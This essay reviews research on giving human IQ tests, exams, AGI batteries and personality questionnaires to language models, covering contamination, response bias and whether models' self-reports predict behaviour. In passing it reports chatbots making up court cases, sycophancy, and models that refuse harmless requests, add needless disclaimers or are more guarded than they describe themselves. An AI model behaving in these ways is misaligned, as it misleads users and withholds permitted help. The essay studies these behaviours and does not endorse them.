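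Ohlsson and colleagues agreed with much of this. They changed the title, and in the 2015 version they warned that the result does not show that ConceptNet has a four-year-old's verbal abilities. They defended the test as an objective way for researchers to compare AI systems and find their weak points, a use that does not require assigning a mental age. The test did reveal a weak point in ConceptNet, which was much worse at explaining why people do things than at defining words.

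### Should machines take IQ tests?

In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, suggested building a single program that could take a standard intelligence test such as the Wechsler scale for adults. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Bringsjord and Schimanski, 2003) turned this suggestion into a research programme called psychometric AI. *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (Bringsjord, 2011) bases the programme on the definition that something is intelligent if and only if it excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence. It then adds tests of creativity and mechanical ability.

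This claim covers all tests, so it is much harder to ridicule than a claim based on one. Evans's program, for example, would fail a test that asked it to define a word. Bringsjord also answered the complaint that programmers would have to prepare a machine for each task. He pointed out that the adult Wechsler test includes general questions in ordinary conversation, such as why car tyres are made of rubber, and that a programmer can't easily prepare for all of them.

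*Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) separately examines two claims in the definition. One is that passing the tests is sufficient for intelligence, so anything that passes is intelligent. The other is that passing is necessary, so anything intelligent passes. The necessity claim is weaker, because an intelligent animal or machine might fail only because it can't handle the instructions or the answer format. Whether passing is sufficient depends on how the machine became able to pass.

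Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, tried to control for that. Watson, an IBM program, had just beaten human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have psychologists build a new battery of tests that would give any computer an actual IQ. At the first level, programmers could supply data and then write methods for organising it. At the second, they had to finalise the methods before the computer received any data, and the computer had to organise it by itself, as people do. Detterman would count a machine as truly intelligent only if it passed the second level.

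Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, agreed that IQ tests were a better target for AI than chess or quiz shows. But they pointed out that the 2003 program had already scored above 100 on several tests, including on questions it had not seen. The psychologists could choose questions that it would fail, but programmers would then improve the program, and the psychologists would have to find new questions. Websites go through the same cycle with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must read to prove they are human. Reading distorted letters distinguishes people from machines for a while, but nobody regards it as a test of intelligence. If examiners chose questions because machines fail them, the resulting test would also distinguish people from machines for a while without measuring intelligence.

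They also objected to giving machines only the questions most closely related to $g$ in people. This would rule out arithmetic, which computers are good at and which is only weakly related to $g$, but it would not rule out continuing a series of numbers, which is strongly related to $g$ and which the 2003 program also did well.

Current language models fit Detterman's second level far better than anything that existed in 2011. They take instructions in ordinary English, and no programmer wrote rules telling them how to continue a series. This removes the objection that someone built the machine for the test. However, the text they learned from includes some IQ questions and their answers.

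### What does an IQ of 145 mean for a model?

Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reported that two models, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT 5.4 Pro, had each scored 145 on the Mensa Norway test, a set of online puzzles. About one person in 740 has an IQ that high. As Besold and colleagues note, IQ ranks people without measuring the distance between them, so a score of 145 doesn't mean 45% more intelligence than average.

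A model can get as many puzzles right as a person with a given IQ, but it has no place of its own in the ranking of people that IQ expresses. Ranking it among other models would require a norm sample of models, and it is unclear which ones belong in it. If the sample included only the ten best, a model with a human-scale IQ of 145 might score 100. If we added a thousand obsolete ones, the same model might score far above average, and its score would change with every new release. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an average machine ridiculous. They add that someone could write a program that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones, so the difficulty of a question can't be inferred from how often machines get it right.

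### Contamination and practice

TrackingAI, a website that gives IQ tests to AI models, uses the public Mensa Norway test and a private test that it keeps offline. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, OpenAI's model o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the private one. About one person in 120 reaches 136, and about one in seven reaches 116. The gap could exist because o3 saw the public questions in training, or because the private test is harder. If the same group of people took both tests and averaged the same score on each, exposure to the public questions would be the more likely explanation.

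Researchers have several ways of looking for contamination:

- They can search the web, or the training data if the developer has released it, for the wording of a question.
- They can reword the question and see whether the model's accuracy falls.
- They can hide one of the answer options and ask the model to supply it. A model that reproduces a wrong option word for word has probably seen the original.
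- They can compare the model's score with its results on new questions of similar difficulty.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies methods of the first three kinds to six leading models on MMLU, the broad knowledge test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) checks questionnaires for contamination by giving a model a questionnaire's name and an item number, and asking for the item's text. A program then compares the meaning of the reply with that of the real item. GPT-4o could also identify an item from a short personality questionnaire and name the trait it counts towards. None of these methods can prove that a model is free of contamination, since a model may benefit from having seen a question that it cannot recite.

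*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reanalyses models' answers to benchmark questions and simulates how contamination affects rankings. The finding in its title is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but it doesn't help with comparisons to people. If contamination adds ten points to every model's score, the models stay in the same order but all move up relative to people.

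Practice is harder to deal with because it doesn't require seeing the actual questions. Someone who works through hundreds of number series will get better at them without getting better at most other things, and a developer can train a model on millions. Davis noticed that a New York science exam for ten-year-olds used very similar questions from year to year, so a system trained on past exams would do unrealistically well on a new one.

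Changing the task gives a better idea of what a model has learned. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites experiments from 2024 in which models' performance collapsed when researchers modified a reasoning task. People coped much better with the changes. This is good evidence that those models had learned something narrower than the ability the task was meant to test, though the models are now old.

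In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) used both an existing test and new questions. They first gave parts of the adult Wechsler test to six models from 2023 and 2024, and clinical psychologists marked the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension, and several models reached the maximum of 150 for working memory. On reasoning about pictures, Claude scored 81, at the 10th percentile, and every other model scored below the 1st percentile.

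The working memory scores deserve little weight. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), an earlier report on similar tests, every model except Gemini Nano got a perfect score for repeating digits, but the digits were in the model's input the whole time. The contrast between the models' results with words and with pictures is more informative, since it was normal for these models but would be a reason to look for brain damage in a person.

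For the second stage, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues produced 428 new questions in nine groups and gave them to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. Some questions were far beyond human limits, such as those with sequences of up to 1,600 digits, while the Wechsler test stops at nine. The newest model's odds of answering correctly were more than 50 times the oldest's, so if the oldest had an even chance on some question, the newest would get it right about 98% of the time. Since the questions were new, remembered answers can't explain this improvement, although training on similar questions may account for some of it.

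The gains were uneven. One set of algebra problems presented the same equations either as written descriptions of balanced scales or as pictures of them. The models came close to mastering the written form but improved much more slowly on the pictures. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret this gap as a bias towards language in the models' design, but they also mention a possible lack of visual training data. Either way, a model must see the pictured scales correctly before it can reason about them, so a low score on the picture problems is weak evidence of poor reasoning.

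A question that is harder for people is not necessarily harder for a model. For their vocabulary questions, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues chose increasingly rare English words, which should have been increasingly hard. The models did about as well on the rare words as on the common ones.

### What a bar or medical exam leaves out

When ChatGPT began to pass university and law exams, the learning scientist Jeremy Roschelle, writing in Communications of the ACM, recalled sitting next to a housepainter on a flight. The man had taught himself physics from encyclopaedias and could talk about almost any topic in it, but his understanding was shallow, and nobody would have mistaken him for a physicist. Roschelle argued that exams can separate physicists from housepainters because test makers try out the questions on people and keep those that distinguish strong students from weak ones, but they had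 never tried out the questions on language models.

Davis attributes the problem to exams leaving out what "any fool knows". Examiners don't ask whether a watermelon will fit into a sandwich bag, or whether folding it would make it fit, because every candidate would get it right. In a sample physics exam for university applicants, Davis found that only eight of 75 questions required any knowledge of the everyday world, mostly in minor ways. Some questions even reward ignorance of it. The New York science exam gave noon temperatures of 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees on four Wednesdays in March and asked for the temperature on the fifth. The expected answer was 54, and it is easier to write a program that gives that answer than one that takes into account that weather doesn't follow such a regular pattern.

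Davis was writing about earlier systems, and current chatbots can explain why nobody can fold a watermelon. This shows only that one gap in ability has closed. The exam did not detect that gap in the earlier systems, and it would not detect a different gap in current ones.

A written medical exam typically describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the diagnosis, so the examiner has already chosen the facts that matter. In a clinic, the doctor has to find those facts, perhaps by questioning a frightened patient who leaves out the most important one. Like the law exam described earlier, the medical exam also doesn't test basic skills that every human candidate has, such as remembering a patient from last week. Even people who pass must also complete supervised training to practise medicine.

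Lawyers who pass the bar exam rarely make up court cases, so the exam has no reason to check for this, but chatbots have done it. Exam marking has the same gap. Davis notes in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* that no exam rewards a candidate for answering "I don't know", and that at best the marking removes the average benefit of guessing. At work, knowing when to stop and look something up may matter more than a few extra correct answers.

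Another weakness of exam percentiles is that they depend on who else took the exam. Many people who take an American bar exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, so the same score ranks higher among February's candidates than among July's, whether a person or a model earned it.

A model that passes a medical exam can answer medical questions of that kind, which is useful in itself. To show that it can also do a doctor's work, someone has to test it on that work.

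### Defining general intelligence with a human battery

Defenders of human tests can answer many of these criticisms by testing more abilities, including those that exam writers assume every candidate has. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes this approach for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analyses of human test results. The model puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

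Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities and give each the same weight. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100%.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
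| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The proposal uses a human model on the ground that people are the only known example of general intelligence. It also avoids some of the problems with IQ. The score is the share of tasks completed, so it doesn't depend on a position in any population. The battery specifies kinds of task, and examiners can write new questions for them, which limits contamination. Many of the tasks are easy for people, and these exposed weaknesses that exams had missed. GPT-5 got nine points out of ten for general knowledge but none of the four available for avoiding made-up facts and none for storing what it learns, results that would prevent a person from practising law or medicine.

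Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a strength can hide a weakness. A model with no lasting memory can seem to remember past work if its user pastes a long record of it into each conversation. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power.

An average doesn't behave like such an engine, because nine strong abilities can make up for one that is missing. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore replaces the simple average with a family of averages:

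$$AGI_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on each of the $n$ abilities, from 0 to 1, and $p$ sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With $p = 0.5$, GPT-5 drops to 49% and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 15%. As $p$ approaches zero, both scores fall to zero, because neither model can store memories. Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded that their total could mislead and that other weights would be reasonable, and they recommended reporting all ten scores.

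A more basic objection is that the ten scores may not measure the same abilities in AI systems as in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a standardised procedure makes results repeatable but does not establish construct validity or measurement invariance in AI systems. The ten-ability model divides ability according to which test results rise and fall together in people. A language model can use the same stretch of input as working memory and as a substitute for long-term memory, so the human boundary between the two may not exist there. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) draws on the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of species as clusters of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. On this view, the ten abilities must support one another, so ticking off each one isn't enough.

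Some psychologists object to using the word "intelligence" for AI systems. *Defining Intelligence* concludes that the evidence better supports artificial achievement and expertise, meaning skill that a system has acquired through training. Among human test takers, a good mark in French shows achievement, while fast early progress in an unfamiliar language is better evidence of intelligence. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories fits this criticism, but its seven out of ten for reasoning about new problems counts against it.

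The battery is most convincing as a list of what a system can and cannot do. GPT-5's score of 57% was evidence against claims in 2025 that it matched an educated adult, and the critics' objections don't weaken that evidence. A later model's score of 100% would be harder to interpret, because the model would still need testing on things an educated adult can do that aren't on the list.

### Proofs of open problems

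AI systems have now solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Unlike the answers to exam questions, which somebody knew before the exam, these proofs could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found them. We also don't need a norm sample to judge the achievement, since a problem usually becomes famous because able mathematicians have tried and failed to solve it.

This is far stronger evidence of mathematical ability than any exam result. It also makes Roschelle's housepainter a poor comparison for these systems, at least in mathematics, because someone with shallow knowledge of a subject doesn't solve its hardest problems.

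A proof is better evidence that a system has an ability than of how strong that ability is. It shows that the system could solve one problem, but not how many attempts it needed or how many similar problems it would fail to solve. People taking an IQ test get one attempt at each question, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model and publish only the successes. These differences don't make the proof less correct, but they make it hard to convert into a score.

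A high score is also weak evidence about other abilities. We would expect a person who solved a famous mathematical problem to be able to say what is missing from a drawing. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that successive models improved slowly at this task while their written algebra approached mastery. Someone who thinks models are highly intelligent can accept this and reply that abilities that occur together in people don't have to occur together in models. That is reasonable, but it removes the main reason for using a short test, which was that performance on a few puzzles could indicate all the other abilities.

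## Do personality questionnaires reveal a personality in a language model?

A model that gives the right answers on an intelligence test has at least solved the problems, but a personality questionnaire has no right answers. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "I worry about things", usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These ratings are informative only if they depend on what the respondents are like.

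Most personality questionnaires that researchers give to language models cover the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe people. These are openness to experience (roughly, curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (being organised and reliable), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). According to *Personality testing of large language models*, the Big Five rest on the hypothesis that everyday language contains words for all the basic differences in personality.

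This makes it reasonable to look for the same traits in a system that learned from human language. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) assume that models pick up psychological traits, "metaphorically speaking", from text by many human authors, and that these traits can influence what the models write. If so, a questionnaire would be an easy way to predict how a model will behave.

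### Forward and reverse items

Some people agree with almost anything on a questionnaire. If every neuroticism item were like "I worry about things", these people would score as neurotic. Test makers therefore mix such forward items with reverse items like "I keep my cool", which a neurotic person should reject. Before averaging, the scorer subtracts each answer to a reverse item from 6, so a 2 counts as a 4.

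An anxious person might give 4 to the first item and 2 to the second, which is reversed to 4, for an average score of 4. Someone who gives 4 to both gets 4 and 2, for an average of 3. Reverse scoring keeps this person from looking neurotic, but the 3 doesn't show that they are moderately neurotic, because they may just tend to agree. Such a tendency to pick one end of the scale, or one option, regardless of the question is called a response bias.

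Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used forward and reverse items to find out whether models differ from each other mainly in their traits or in their response biases. They describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

- $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
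- $k_j$ is $+1$ for a forward item and $-1$ for a reverse item.
- $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level.
- $b_i$ is the respondent's bias, which is positive for someone who leans towards high numbers and negative for someone who leans towards low ones.
- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise.

Over many items the noise roughly averages out. The respondent's average raw answer to the forward items, $F_i$, and to the reverse items, $R_i$, are then

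$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i \qquad\qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

A higher trait level raises one average and lowers the other, whereas a higher bias raises both. The covariance of the two averages, which is positive if they tend to rise together across respondents, is therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, R) = \mathrm{Cov}(\theta + b,\; -\theta + b) = \mathrm{Var}(b) - \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The constant $2m$ drops out because it is the same for everyone, and the two terms that involve both $\theta$ and $b$ cancel. The covariance is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who agree more with the worrying items agree less with the calm ones, and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

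Meyer and colleagues also assume that trait and bias are unrelated. Both averages then have the same variance, $\mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \mathrm{Var}(b)$, and the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between the averages:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \mathrm{Var}(b)} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

### A model that answers 4 to everything

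The same equations give an estimate of each respondent's trait and bias:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \frac{F_i - R_i}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b_i = \frac{F_i + R_i}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model answers 4 to every item. Both of its averages are 4, so its estimated trait level is $3 + 0/2 = 3$ and its estimated bias is $8/2 - 3 = 1$. The same is true for all five traits, so the model scores 3 on each. This profile looks like that of a moderate, well-balanced person, although the content of the questions had no effect on the answers.

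A model's profile also depends on which items the researcher chose. The neuroticism scale that Meyer and colleagues used has 33 forward and 27 reverse items, so a model that answered 4 out of 5 to every item would score 3.1. It would score 4 and look anxious if given only the forward items, or score 2 and look calm if given only the reverse items.

Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested answered all 300 items with the same number.

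### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

The 300 items came from the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had already completed. Meyer and colleagues gave it to 46 models with openly available weights and ten commercial ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model received every item in a new conversation, at a temperature of zero where the researchers could set it. They treated each model as one respondent and calculated the correlation between the forward and reverse averages:

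| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

People who agreed that they worry tended to deny that they keep their cool, but models that agreed with the first statement tended to agree with the second too. Response bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between models. When Meyer and colleagues left out the five models that always gave the same number, the correlations between regular items and reverse items, which describe the opposite trait, were still positive, from 0.55 to 0.74. Trouble with words like "not" doesn't explain the result either, since it hardly changed when they used only reverse items without a negation.

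These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't rule out a trait that all models share. If every developer trained its models to be equally calm, the models would not differ in neuroticism, and bias would account for nearly all the remaining differences. But the estimated neuroticism levels should then be well below the midpoint, and most estimates were close to the midpoint for all five traits.

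The bias is smaller in more capable models. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, it fell only slightly as models got larger (correlations between −0.14 and −0.25, none statistically significant). The commercial models' typical bias was smaller, about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion.

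Meyer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even the best models are outside the human range. They base this on the average human profile, which had a bias of 0.09 across several questionnaires and tasks, compared with 0.23 for the commercial models and 0.48 for the open ones. Averaging over thousands of people removes their careless mistakes, but it also cancels real biases that run in opposite directions, so this comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The study included only ten commercial models, so it is hard to say how far the best ones are from an ordinary person.

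### How response bias looks like reliability

Suppose one model answers 4 to every item and another answers 2. On a questionnaire with only forward items, they score 4 and 2. Every item ranks them in the same order, so the questionnaire appears to measure a large difference in some trait with perfect consistency. If half the items are reverse items, both models score 3.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 scales and tasks, most of them about attitudes to risk. They measured how well the items in each one agreed, using the average correlation between two items. The usual summary of such agreement is Cronbach's alpha, which for $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ is

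$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k - 1)\,\bar r}$$

On scales where all or nearly all items were forward, $\bar r$ averaged 0.61 in models and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good or excellent. On scales evenly balanced between forward and reverse items, $\bar r$ was close to zero. The correlation between the proportion of reverse items and $\bar r$ was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people, so in models the make-up of a scale almost entirely determined how reliable it appeared.

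Replacing questionnaires with behavioural tasks did not help. In one task, the respondent chooses between two lotteries labelled A and B. If the risky one is always B, a model that tends to choose the letter B will appear risk-seeking. The researcher has to make A the risky option half the time, which serves the same purpose as a reverse item in a questionnaire.

The source of the bias is unclear. Training on human approval could make a model agree too readily, but that would not explain why some models in the study leaned towards low numbers. A tendency to give answers that look good would not produce the pattern either, because a model that favoured calm-sounding answers would reject items about worrying and accept items about being calm, and its answers would then look like a trait.

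### The missing five factors

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had already found a bias towards agreement in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They compared the models with more than a million people who had taken a 50-item questionnaire online. For each respondent, they reversed the scores on the reverse items and subtracted their average from that of the forward items. In the notation above, this difference is $(\theta + b) - (\theta - b) = 2b$. It was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's value was higher than 89% of people's, which is unusual but within the human range.

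Sühr and colleagues then looked for the five traits in the models' answers to the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2. Without personas, the models' answers varied too little for a factor analysis, so they had each model answer as 100 different personas. In people's answers, the items form five fairly distinct groups, one for each trait. No model produced this pattern under any of the prompts, so the questionnaire lacked measurement invariance between people and these models.

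Alpha was as high as 0.94 for Llama 2, even though the expected structure fitted its answers badly. The result for GPT-4 was less clear and depended on how the analysis modelled each trait. When it treated each trait as a single factor, a standard index of fit was 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people, both well below the 0.95 that researchers usually want. When it divided each trait into three narrower ones, as the test's makers intended, the index rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 or less for GPT-4. The questionnaire's finer structure therefore appears in people's answers, though imperfectly, but not in GPT-4's.

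Three old models playing invented characters are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models from 49 families. The researchers first assessed whether the items in five Big Five questionnaires were suitable for language models. The original items were unsuitable, but adapted versions could be suitable, so the researchers used the questionnaire that did best in this assessment.

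Better wording made the items more suitable, but the scores still did not work as they do in people. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits, which are largely separate in people, merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. A shared tendency to give a favourable description could produce this result, and there is some evidence for such a tendency. Zierahn and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored higher on socially desirable traits than the base versions of the same models.

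### Rewording and translation

If a score reflects a trait, it should stay about the same when the questions are changed in ways that don't affect their meaning. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) rephrased items from established questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. They then compared the consistency of 17 models across the two versions with that of 150 Americans who answered both. Most models were about as consistent as the people.

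Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism questionnaire. A respondent who strongly disagrees with a statement should say so whether that option is first or last. A model that tends to pick a particular number or position would change its answers in this way, because that number or position now has the opposite meaning. Changing the colon in "Your answer:" to a question mark had less effect but still changed some answers.

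In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how large such effects are compared with the personality under test. They had 13 small open models answer as five characters, using five versions of each character's description, the instructions, the items and the answer labels (such as 1 to 5, A to E or I to V). The researchers wrote their own rewordings of the descriptions and based the other versions on published research, trying to keep the meaning the same throughout.

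Switching between two prompts with the same meaning typically shifted a model's answers by half a step to a full step on the five-point scale. For many items, these changes in wording and labels explained more of the variation than the choice of character did. Changing the labels or instructions usually mattered more than rephrasing the item. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the character descriptions may have contained little information about personality, which would make the characters' effect look small. The characters' effect also grew with model size, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may overstate the problem in leading models.

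Translation is a harder test because a Chinese and an English item may differ slightly in meaning, even for people. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine commercial models in both languages. Compared with their English answers, the models' Chinese answers tended to put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. The models also scored lower on agreeableness and emotional stability in Chinese. The shift varied in size between models and was smallest for GPT-5.4. A claim that one model is more agreeable than another should therefore include the language of the test.

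### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A questionnaire with odd statistical properties could still be useful if models that describe themselves as cautious also act cautiously. Jung and colleagues compared their questionnaires with tasks that a user might give a model. For sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women, then counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

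Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. With only 17 models, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.78, so this is modest support. The scores matched behaviour less well. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for their warmth. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

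The study tested each kind of prejudice with only one task, and counting words like "warm" is a rough measure of sexism. But someone who used the questionnaires to choose the least prejudiced model could easily have chosen one of the worst.

A defender could argue that the human questionnaires ask about the wrong things. Contreras (2026) tested that explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using the previously mentioned questionnaire written for models. Its items cover habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras found five factors in half of the data: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each had an alpha of at least 0.93, and all five reappeared in the other half.

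Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests from the same models and asked 151 people to rate a sample of them for the same five qualities:

| Quality | Correlation between self-description and human ratings |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.40 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 |
| Deference | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 |

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of them was 0.09. The ratings were not perfectly reliable, so even an ideal questionnaire could have reached only 0.55 to 0.78. Guardedness is the most informative trait because people rated it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters found it much more guarded than average. Even for verbosity, the models' self-descriptions barely predicted how many words they wrote (0.12).

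Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. Their ratings of responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the tested models' self-descriptions, compared with 0.18 for the human ratings. The sample was too small to be sure that this difference is real, but if it is, a developer who used only AI judges to check such a questionnaire would greatly overestimate how well it works.

### When self-descriptions do predict behaviour

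Big Five scores predict single actions poorly even in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared a Big Five questionnaire with questions about a specific intention, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. In people, such stated intentions correlate at about 0.47 with their later actions.

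The researchers gave 11 models the Big Five and intention questions, along with tasks that tested risk-taking, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions). They ran each model many times with different settings and checked whether its answers and behaviour changed together. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the intention questions predicted behaviour on these three tasks about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40. The most predictive Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07.

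The model's earlier answers were still in that conversation, so it may only have been staying consistent with them. When the questions and the behavioural test were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' self-descriptions stayed fairly similar across the two setups, but their behaviour changed, so the questions appear to have influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

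This is the best evidence that a model's self-description can contain information about its behaviour, but only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, showed a clear positive link overall in separate conversations. It also supports the use of narrow questions about a particular task, whereas personality tests are appealing because a few general questions are meant to be informative about behaviour in many situations.

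### Evidence for valid personality scores

The most prominent defence of personality testing is *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models* (2025), the published version of *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models and found that scores were reliable and valid for some models under specific prompts. The evidence was stronger for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. Prompts could also give a model a chosen personality, which then appeared in the text it wrote. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says the method lets researchers check how well a test predicts real behaviour, and argues that rules about AI personality are pointless if nobody knows what they are measuring.

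*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the clearest positive results with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. The researchers took 100 short character descriptions from an existing dataset and added their own sentences describing a psychological problem, in weak or strong form, or its opposite. For example, a character might have intrusive thoughts and count compulsively. A model then answered the questionnaire as that character, and the researchers checked whether the score on the matching scale moved in the expected direction.

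In large models trained to follow instructions, it did so in 98% to 100% of cases for strong descriptions and 95% to 97% for opposite ones. Smaller models were about two percentage points less accurate. Alpha was mostly around 0.8, similar to the value in people.

The inventory also contains validity scales, which help clinicians notice careless or dishonest patients. One of them flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered "true" to 96% of the statements. Another detects contradictory answers, and the models it flagged also had unreliable scores on the other scales. These checks can identify a model with a strong response bias before anyone interprets its profile.

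The results show that the scales can distinguish between characters played by a capable model, but not what the model is like when it isn't playing one. An actor who answers a good questionnaire as a nervous clerk and then as a fearless pilot should get very different scores, but neither score would measure how nervous the actor is.

This also explains much of the disagreement with Meyer and colleagues, who tested models without assigning characters. When a prompt describes a worrier, a model's answers can reflect the fact that worriers seldom stay calm, but with no character assigned, the same model can tend to choose one number on the response scale whatever the question. Tests with assigned characters are therefore useful to a company that wants a chatbot to play a cheerful tutor, but not to someone who wants to know whether a model is reckless when it has no character to play.

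### A stable profile and a human trait

Shao and colleagues tested models without assigned characters and found stable profiles. Each of the nine models completed the seven questionnaires five times in each language. The models generally presented themselves as considerate and emotionally stable, with little desire to dominate others, but they differed in the details. Kimi-K2 scored highest on dominance, for example, while the two Claude models were very similar to each other. Shao and colleagues also trained a program on some of the runs. From the answers alone, it correctly identified which model had produced a new run about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It still reached 73% to 78% at best when trained on one language and tested on the other.

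These results are compatible with the 3% figure from Zierahn and colleagues. A program can recognise a model from small, regular differences across 157 items, even if the models' average trait scores are close together. It can also use differences unrelated to traits. For example, a model that answers 4 to every item and one that answers 2 to every item have perfectly stable profiles and are easy to tell apart.

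Stable answers are also weaker evidence of personality in a model than in a person. Someone who retakes a questionnaire after eight weeks has had changing moods and experiences in between, so similar answers suggest that something lasting lies behind them. A model that starts a new conversation has had no experiences since the last one. Given the same text, it assigns nearly the same probabilities to each answer unless the developer has updated it, so repeating the questionnaire mostly tests how much random choice affects the answers. Similar profiles in two languages are stronger evidence, but a response bias could also carry over from one language to another.

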